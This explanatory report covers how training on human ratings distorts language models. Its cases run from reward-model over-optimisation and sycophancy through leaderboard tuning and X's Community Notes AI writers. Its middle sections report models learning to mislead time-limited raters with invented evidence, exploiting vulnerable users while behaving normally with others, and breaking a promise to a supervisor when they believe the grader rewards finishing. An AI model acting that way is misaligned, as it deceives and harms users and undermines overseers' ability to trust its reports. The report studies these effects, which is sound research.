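The result also depended on unusually careful raters. In an earlier project of this kind, raters had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the project's summaries were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and told them to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who will read nothing else. The raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed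 with each other. They also scored accuracy and coverage separately, and the trained models did better on both. This is good evidence of real improvement, but few websites could supervise their readers so closely.

The team then tested the effect of further training. They used an earlier version of the reward model to train a range of summarisers, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light training made people like the summaries more. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while raters' actual preference fell, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries with higher scores less.

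A developer who looked only at the reward model's scores would have missed the turning point. The reward model had been trained on a limited number of comparisons, and heavy training against it produced summaries unlike any in those comparisons. It also favoured longer summaries more than the human raters did. When an editor had improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

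Older automatic measures did worse. ROUGE scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a human-written one. It agreed with raters about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the starting models, but about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the trained models. A measure can therefore lose its value just because the text it measures has changed, so a site that validated its quality score on last year's summaries can't assume the score still works.

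### Over-optimisation when the raters are always right

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained language models to score highly on the smaller reward models while recording the gold score.

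The ratings in this experiment contained no mistakes, because the gold score was correct by definition. Over-optimisation still happened, with the gold score rising at first and then falling, so careful, honest raters are not enough to prevent it. The reward model has to predict how raters would judge text they have never seen, and training favours text for which those predictions are too high.

Gao and colleagues found that the rise and fall in the gold score followed a simple curve. They used d, the square root of a model's KL distance from the starting model, to measure how far the model had moved, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. Two constants, a and b, describe the early gain and how quickly it disappears. The curve differs slightly between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

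| | Gold score at distance d | Highest at | Back to zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − bd) | d = a/(2b) | 2 times that distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | 2.7 times that distance |

For best-of-n, the KL distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 (invented values), quality peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain is lost only at about 200 billion answers. A site that generates five summaries and displays the one with the highest predicted rating therefore runs little risk of this kind of error. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

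Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model can explain part of the pattern. If a summary's score is its true quality plus random noise, and the two vary equally, a summary that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in true quality. With such noise, true quality would still rise as long as the score did, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. The reward model's errors may sometimes be far larger than such noise would produce, or they may grow as the text becomes stranger.

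Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak and reduced the decline that followed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. Larger language models gained less from training against the reward model, but they didn't exploit its errors any sooner.

The KL penalty raised the predicted score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

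Both studies used models from the GPT-3 family, which are small by today's standards, and training methods have changed since. Many developers now use direct alignment algorithms, which adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods produce the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, and the curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

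The effect of collecting more ratings is still poorly understood. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but never found a formula for its effect. A site that collects thousands of new votes each month would need such a formula to calculate how much harder it could safely train.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy has a different cause: the raters' own choices favour the wrong answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined existing training data in which people had compared answers. They were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after the researchers allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

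This finding alone doesn't show that training makes a model more sycophantic, since a small preference might be outweighed by other things raters care about. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training has this effect. They considered questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

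Under a KL penalty of strength β, training favours an answer with score r in proportion to exp(r/β). Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is the same measure of variety that governs repeated selection. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p is close to zero and a biased reward has almost nothing to amplify. A model that already knows its facts, and sticks to them whatever the user believes, is therefore partly protected.

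When the penalty is strong, training favours the group of answers with the higher average score. When it is weak, a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 1, while 90 per cent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10 per cent, which are unusually charming, score 5. The agreeing answers then average only 0.5. If the two groups start out equally common, training with a strong penalty (β = 10) reduces the share of agreeing answers to 49 per cent. With a weak penalty (β = 1), the share rises to 85 per cent, and nearly all of those answers are charming ones. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after a first round of training with the strong penalty would therefore miss the problem.

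Shapira and colleagues also asked which patterns of choice give the reward model this bias. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer matter, and a lopsided result counts for more than a narrow one, so raters who firmly reject a few blatant errors can offset a mild general preference for agreement. Suppose that agreeing answers win 60 per cent of the time in nine out of ten comparisons and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. They win 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average of the log-odds, which determines the learned scores if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, slightly favours correction.

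To measure how often reward models score agreement with a mistake above a correction, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

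The researchers then used a reward model to choose the best of several answers from an ordinary language model. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the scores had favoured agreement and reduced it where they had favoured correction. This is largely expected, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the questions and to pick the answers. A model trained with full RLHF was also more sycophantic than its starting model across all the questions together, which is better evidence that the bias survives ordinary training. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, but they did not train a model with it.

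It is less clear why raters favour agreement. They may find a supportive answer kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is right. In the second case, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ordinary chatbot users do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would make a model more sycophantic than training on comparisons by independent paid raters.

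Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of agreeing with the user, is mainly a problem for chatbots, because a hotel summary has no single user to agree with. But the same formula applies to any feature that raters favour. For example, it gives the conditions under which training makes summaries more cheerful.

### Raters who can't check

Raters may want correct answers and still be unable to identify them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this using programming problems and questions about long passages of text, all with known right answers. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct.

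After RLHF, the model was better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and about 18 points for the programs. The trained model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and some of its faulty programs passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The researchers had not asked for this behavior, but training made it more common because it earned approval.

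This is drift in its simplest form, because approval rose and an independent measure of accuracy did not. The time limit probably made the raters easier to mislead, and an expert with a whole afternoon would have caught more errors. But most people who rate text online spend much less than ten minutes on it, and a reader who clicks "helpful" under a hotel summary has usually not read the reviews it is based on.

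More data would do little to solve this problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, extra comparisons helped because they made the reward model better at predicting the raters' judgments, which were correct. When raters are fooled, a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly will give high scores to whatever fools them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on users' reactions instead of paid raters' judgments. Another language model simulated the users, who wanted help with everyday matters such as booking a trip or talking through a personal problem. Some of these users reacted positively to manipulation. For instance, a user might approve when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit that they wanted an excuse to continue.

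The models reliably learned to exploit such users. In one version of the experiment, only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. The models learned to recognise them from what they wrote and to manipulate them, while behaving normally with everybody else. Ordinary spot checks would probably miss this, since 49 conversations in 50 would look fine. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter the training data, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

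The experiment shows how training affects a model if some users reward manipulation, but because its users were simulated, it can't show how many real people would do so, or how consistently. An average rating hides the problem, as a spot check does, because satisfaction rises both among users the model serves well and among those it harms.

### Learning what the grader wants

In all these experiments, training makes certain kinds of answer more common. A capable model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and then producing that. A grader is whatever scores the model's outputs during training, whether a person, a reward model or a program. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves exactly like one trying to do the job well.

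Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They took copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing what different parties wanted. In one version of the documents, the automated program that grades code favored one programming style and users preferred another. A second version reversed these preferences. A model that aims only to satisfy users should follow their preference in both cases.

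The contrast between two parties was essential. When the documents described only one party's taste, models tended to generalise it to everyone else, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents named.

The researchers tested three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little from the earliest copy to the latest, so later copies had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend towards the grader was clear on some tasks but weak or uncertain on others.

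A second test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late copy of o3 | 87% | 9% |

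In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late copy kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less often when it believed the reverse. It would have scored excellently on a test that measured its honesty only when it knew the grader rewarded honesty.

Before applying the method to o3, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right one. However, a model trained to please users still appeared to favor the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how that model was trained, but the result is a reason to trust the change between early and late copies more than the exact size of any one measurement.

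They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training increased the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The grader in these documents was a program that checks code, and nobody has yet shown the same result for human raters of summaries. If the result holds for them too, ratings could influence a language model in a way that the mathematical models of the loop leave out. In those models, raters' preferences affect the summaries one round of selection at a time. A language model that had learned in general what readers reward could apply this at once to subjects on which it had never been rated.

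Researchers have only begun to explain when training teaches models to work out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that this habit is more likely to develop when the training tasks are varied. A trick that works on only one kind of task earns rewards only there, so training reinforces it less often as the number of kinds grows. Working out what the grader wants can earn rewards on every kind. In the post's model, this habit comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

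Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes a similar prediction using a more developed framework. The framework separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that researchers can measure each one. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. The variety that developers usually add to stop a model from learning narrow tricks could therefore encourage reward-seeking.

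Accurate graders do not prevent reward-seeking and may encourage it, because a consistent grader is easier to predict. The harm comes later, when the grader is wrong or absent, or when the model misjudges what the grader will reward.

### Lost variety

Training on ratings can also make outputs more alike, even if every output is accurate. One cause is that training turns a preference held by a modest majority of raters into one that the model's outputs almost always follow. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse and trace it to the KL penalty.

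Suppose again that 60 per cent of raters prefer agreeable summaries and that the starting model writes both styles equally often. One round of training raises the share of agreeable summaries to 60 per cent if β = 1, matching the raters' preference, but to 98 per cent if β = 0.1.

Setting β to 1 avoids this only if the starting model has no tendency either way. If it already writes agreeable summaries 60 per cent of the time, β = 1 gives 69 per cent, because training multiplies the raters' preference by the model's existing tendency. A larger β moves the result back toward that tendency and a smaller one moves it toward the majority's preference, so the correct value would differ from one question to the next. Xiao and colleagues instead propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the trained model's proportions match those of the raters.

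In this example, the plain style nearly disappears even though 40 per cent of people prefer it, no rater is mistaken, and the reward model has learned the preference correctly. Better raters would not help, because the loss comes from training for the highest average score when people disagree.

A second cause does depend on the raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, even if it is no better than the alternative. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They found that when raters had judged two answers equally correct, the raters tended to consider the more typical one more helpful. They measured how typical a text was by the probability that a language model gave it before any training on ratings.

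This bias strengthens the starting model's existing habits. If raters add c times the logarithm of a text's starting probability to its score, the ratio between the trained model's probabilities for two equally good texts is the starting ratio raised to the power 1 + c/β. For example, a model might begin 60 per cent of its summaries with "Guests love" and 40 per cent with "Guests report", and raters might find the two openings equally good but the first slightly more familiar. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and training raises the share of "Guests love" to 92 per cent.

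Typicality bias could grow in a feedback loop, because readers who see "Guests love" above every hotel will find the phrase even more familiar. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because they studied existing human ratings.

The same study found that much of the lost variety is recoverable. Asking a model for several answers with the probability of each, instead of a single answer, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The model could evidently still produce less typical answers, but had become unlikely to give them first. A site that wanted plainer summaries might therefore get some of them back by changing its instructions, without needing an earlier copy of the model or new training data. However, the pool receives only the text that the site publishes, so later summaries don't benefit from answers the model could have given but didn't.

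## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company later published two accounts of what went wrong.

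### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets. The April update combined changes to how feedback was used, how the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

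A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If thumbs make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. Neither signal has changed its preference, but training now pushes the model the other way. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.)

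Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The company released the model because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

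The trial was a weak safeguard against this error. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so it was partly checking the model with the kind of rating it had just used to train it. A good result was likely even if the model had drifted rather than improved.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

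Users liked the model in the trial, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days, and it is not obvious why. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer, and someone may enjoy a compliment at first but tire of repeated ones. Average ratings may also have hidden serious harm to a few people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare problem would have affected many of them after the release.

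OpenAI established that the model had become more sycophantic, that its tests had missed this, and that it had added the thumbs signal, but it only suspected that the signal was a cause. In the second account, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

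Restoring the old version did not show what effect the thumbs signal had, because it removed all the changes at once. A better test would be to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models. OpenAI normally tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each of these had looked beneficial on its own. Neither account reports a test of the full combination with only the thumbs signal removed. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the ratings or the training system.

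The episode was also too short to show a complete loop. The sycophantic model was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI did not say whether it trained any later model on the ratings from those days.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when trial users like the model. It also planned early trials with volunteers and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The sycophancy tests are a more direct safeguard than long-term satisfaction, since a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side.

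### Higher ratings for flattering advice

Later experiments support the suspicion that users reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each participant talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version was instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

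Participants rated the approving chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Yet afterwards they were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The gap in ratings is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, the reported margin of error implies that a random user of the approving chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the disapproving one about 59 per cent of the time. That figure is close to the preference for agreeable summaries in the earlier worked example, where repeated retraining made that style dominant.

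However, the experiment shows only that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that takes the other side. A balanced chatbot might have scored as well as the flattering one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right.

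Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, partly address that last problem. Participants imagined themselves as the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They again gave the approving answers higher ratings. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval swayed their judgement just as much. An "AI-generated" label would therefore probably not stop a flattering answer from affecting its readers.

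The researchers also measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. On general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. This counts only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, which were 885 of 3,027 for a typical model. The researchers report that models also approved much more often than people when answers were counted in other ways.

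In another test, the models judged 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had found to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. A model that answered at random would do so 50 per cent of the time, so this result alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the writers or judging poorly.

The April update can't explain this approval, because the GPT-4o that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested dated from November 2024, according to an earlier version of their paper (2025). User ratings may still explain some of it, since OpenAI's first account suggests that the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in some form before the update. The researchers finished testing in August 2025, and GPT-5 was among the newest models they included, so the results may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026.

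Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. They did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so this claim depends on training experiments like those of Sharma and Shapira.

### Models tuned to public votes

Developers also learn from ratings on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

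These votes can change models in two ways. Developers can enter several unreleased versions under code names and release the one voters like most. They can also train on what they learn from the contests. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site gave developers their unreleased models' scores and samples of up to 20 per cent of the votes. Arena's April 2026 rules still allow multiple private versions, and the site shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models.

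Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest example of a model tuned for votes. An experimental version took second place on LMArena in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that people who tried the public version found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental one. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model for human preference. Meta's aim of pleasing voters is better documented than the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy, though outsiders still don't know how Meta customised the model.

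Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release. They argue that choosing the best of many scores inflates a developer's ranking, and their simulations suggested gains of roughly 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions. LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6 per cent of contests.

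The two sides disagree partly because a version can come first for two reasons. It may have had lucky votes, and new votes will then correct its score. Or voters may like it more, and its lead will last. LMArena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But that argument assumes that voters prefer better answers. If they prefer longer or more cheerful ones, new votes from similar people won't correct the ranking.

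Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores don't indicate a real difference. But this also means that luck can move a model past four competitors.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model on different mixtures of text to test the effect of training on the site's data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from the site's users. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

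| Share of training text from Chatbot Arena | Contests won against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged the contests, so the experiment did not measure votes. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence of drift, because a model can get better at answering open-ended requests without getting better at a multiple-choice knowledge test. The experiment shows that the site's data made a model much better at satisfying a judge on similar requests, but not whether its answers were more accurate.

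Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Adjusting scores for style

The operator had already tried to separate what a model says from how it says it. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula behind the scores. The log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

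(strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B).

The program estimates both the models' strengths and γ, the effect of style, from the votes. If long answers win more often than their models' other results would predict, γ for length rises, and models that write long answers get less credit for their wins. The researchers measured length as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so an extra 20 words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. They also counted headings, bold text and lists.

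Of the style features, response length had the largest effect. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. But the method can overcorrect. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, so the formula may count some of that quality as style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang suggest randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

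*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the adjustment to tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. These raw figures probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because positive answers may also be longer or come from better models. Once the formula included all the features, length counted more than five times as much as any other, and the number of emojis hardly mattered. Llama 4's experimental version still dropped in the ranking, as did Grok-3, while Claude 3.7 rose.

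An adjusted ranking gives developers less reason to make answers long or cheerful just to climb it. But it does not change the votes themselves, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still teach the model to write whatever voters like. The effects of style also vary between tasks. In August 2025, the operator left its ranking of search tools unadjusted while it studied those effects, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

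New biases have also appeared as the site has changed. In March 2026, it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into contests partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Voters may have grown used to that company's style, in which case earlier outputs influenced later ratings, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that another model from the same company began. The site now adjusts for both biases.

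Since June 2026, Arena has also used what users do, such as downloading a file, asking for another attempt or expressing disapproval, to rank models that carry out longer tasks. These signals have faults too. One score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed. Arena changed it in September to credit models for getting things right the first time. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Users may well give a false report a thumbs-up if they believe it.

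## Community Notes: a loop in daily use

X publishes almost everything behind Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to misleading posts, whereas companies that train chatbots on their users' ratings keep those ratings private. Anyone can download the notes, the ratings and the program that decides which notes to display. Since September 2025, language models have written some of the notes, and X has trained at least one of those models on how people rated earlier notes. Outsiders can therefore follow most of a working feedback loop, although a few parts are still not public.

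Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with sources, and other volunteers rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If the note reaches the status Currently Rated Helpful, X shows it to everyone, beneath the post. A note that raters reject becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful, and the rest stay under Needs More Ratings, where only volunteers see them. Only about one note in ten is ever displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) describes how a displayed note can lose its status or regain it as more ratings arrive.

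### Scoring notes across a political divide

If a simple majority decided, whichever political camp had more volunteers could display its own notes and block the other side's. X instead uses bridging, which means scoring a note highly only when people who usually disagree both approve of it. The program turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the formula at its core:

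rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater term measures how generous a person's ratings generally are. The rater factor is the person's position on a scale that the program works out from past agreements and disagreements, without asking anyone about politics. Left-leaning raters tend to have negative values and right-leaning raters positive ones, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The note factor measures how strongly a note appeals to one end of that scale.

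The note term is the approval that the other terms can't account for, and it determines whether X displays the note. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, a note is displayed if this term is at least 0.4. The program estimates all the values together, choosing those that predict the ratings with the smallest squared error. It also penalizes large values so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score.

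Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and raters on the left have a factor of −1 and those on the right +1. Ninety people on the left all call a note helpful, and ten on the right all call it unhelpful. Leaving the penalty aside, the formula fits these ratings exactly if

0.3 + note term − note factor = 1 (left)

0.3 + note term + note factor = 0 (right)

which gives a note term of 0.2 and a note factor of −0.5. The note stays hidden although 90 per cent of its raters liked it. Another thousand approving ratings from the left would change nothing, because the note factor already accounts for them. If 80 per cent of each side called a different note helpful, its note term would be 0.5 and X would display it.

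Bridging does not correct for a preference that both sides share. If raters on the left and right both like confident prose, or both overlook the same mistake, their approval raises the note term.

### The proposal to train on these ratings

Li and colleagues, who hoped for a "virtuous cycle", proposed in their 2025 paper that people and language models should both write notes while only people rate them. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. In the proposed training method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model would predict how raters with different outlooks would each judge a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note term, and training would make drafts with a high value more likely. Ordinary RLHF often learns from a small group of paid raters, whereas this method would reward appeal across a large and divided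 population.

The paper's warning about polished but misleading notes also covers their sources, since a model might assemble solid-looking evidence for almost any claim. The paper also warns that volunteers might lose interest if machines wrote most of the notes, that the extra notes might overwhelm raters, and that notes might converge on an inoffensive style. Li and colleagues expect a model that only maximises its predicted score to find "a safe, bland optimum" quickly, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new.

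### The Community Writer

X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025, through an interface that any developer can apply to use. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, one of which is done by a model trained on past ratings. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. Ratings therefore determine which AI writers produce the most text, even if no developer retrains a model.

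The largest of these writers is X's own Community Writer, a chain of several models. One predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and the writer ignores most other posts. Two versions of X's language model Grok then research the post and draft notes. One is an ordinary version with detailed instructions, and the other, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes like those people have found helpful.

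Each version drafts up to three notes, and a model trained on past ratings and note outcomes picks the best. The chosen drafts then go through several filters. One is another specially trained Grok that predicts whether raters will approve. A second blocks drafts that repeat a recognisable mistake from the writer's recent record, which consists of its last 100 displayed notes and the last 100 that raters rejected or that it withdrew because of poor ratings. A third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages to check that a source shows the image or video in question.

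After the writer submits a note, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks unlikely to succeed. The model can delete a note after three ratings if its confidence is very high, and after five in less clear cases. A note generally needs about ten ratings before X can display it, so early deletion saves volunteers from rating notes that would probably fail.

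The models do most of the selection. During four weeks in June 2026, the largest of the writer's feeds contained 682,889 posts. The first model passed 116,649 of them, and Grok drafted notes for 76,787. The filters let through notes on 8,981, and 946 of those posts ended up with a displayed note. Volunteers saw a note for fewer than one in eight of the posts that had a draft. This is exposure bias again, because if a filter wrongly blocks a good note, no rating will reveal the error unless another writer makes the same point.

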